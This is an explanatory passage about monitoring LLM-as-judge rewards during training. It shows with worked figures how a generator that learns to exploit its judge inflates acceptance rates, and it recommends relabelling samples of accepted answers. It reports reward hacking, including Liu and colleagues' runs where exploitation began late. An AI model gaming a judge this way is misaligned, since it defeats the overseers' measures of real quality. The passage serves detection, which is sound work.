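Training the generator changes the answers the judge has to grade. If the generator's mistakes become subtler or begin to exploit the judge, the false acceptance rate rises even though the judge stays the same.

The acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether the generator has improved or the judge has started accepting more wrong answers. Suppose the rate rises from 60% to 80% during training. With the original error rates, the correction formula gives an accuracy of (0.80 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 83%. But if the judge now accepts 70% of wrong answers, the true accuracy is (0.80 − 0.70) / (0.90 − 0.70), or 50%, the same as before the rise.

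The developer needs fresh labels for answers from later versions of the generator. One inexpensive check is to label 100 accepted answers from each version. In this example, 75% of accepted answers were right before training and 56% afterwards, a drop large enough to detect with samples of that size. If this percentage falls while the reward rises, the developer should stop training and inspect the wrong answers the judge accepted.

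Checks should continue throughout training, because the model can start exploiting the judge late, as it did in Liu and colleagues' long training runs. An extra check should follow any sudden rise in reward. Replacing or retraining the judge also requires new measurements, because the new judge may accept different mistakes.
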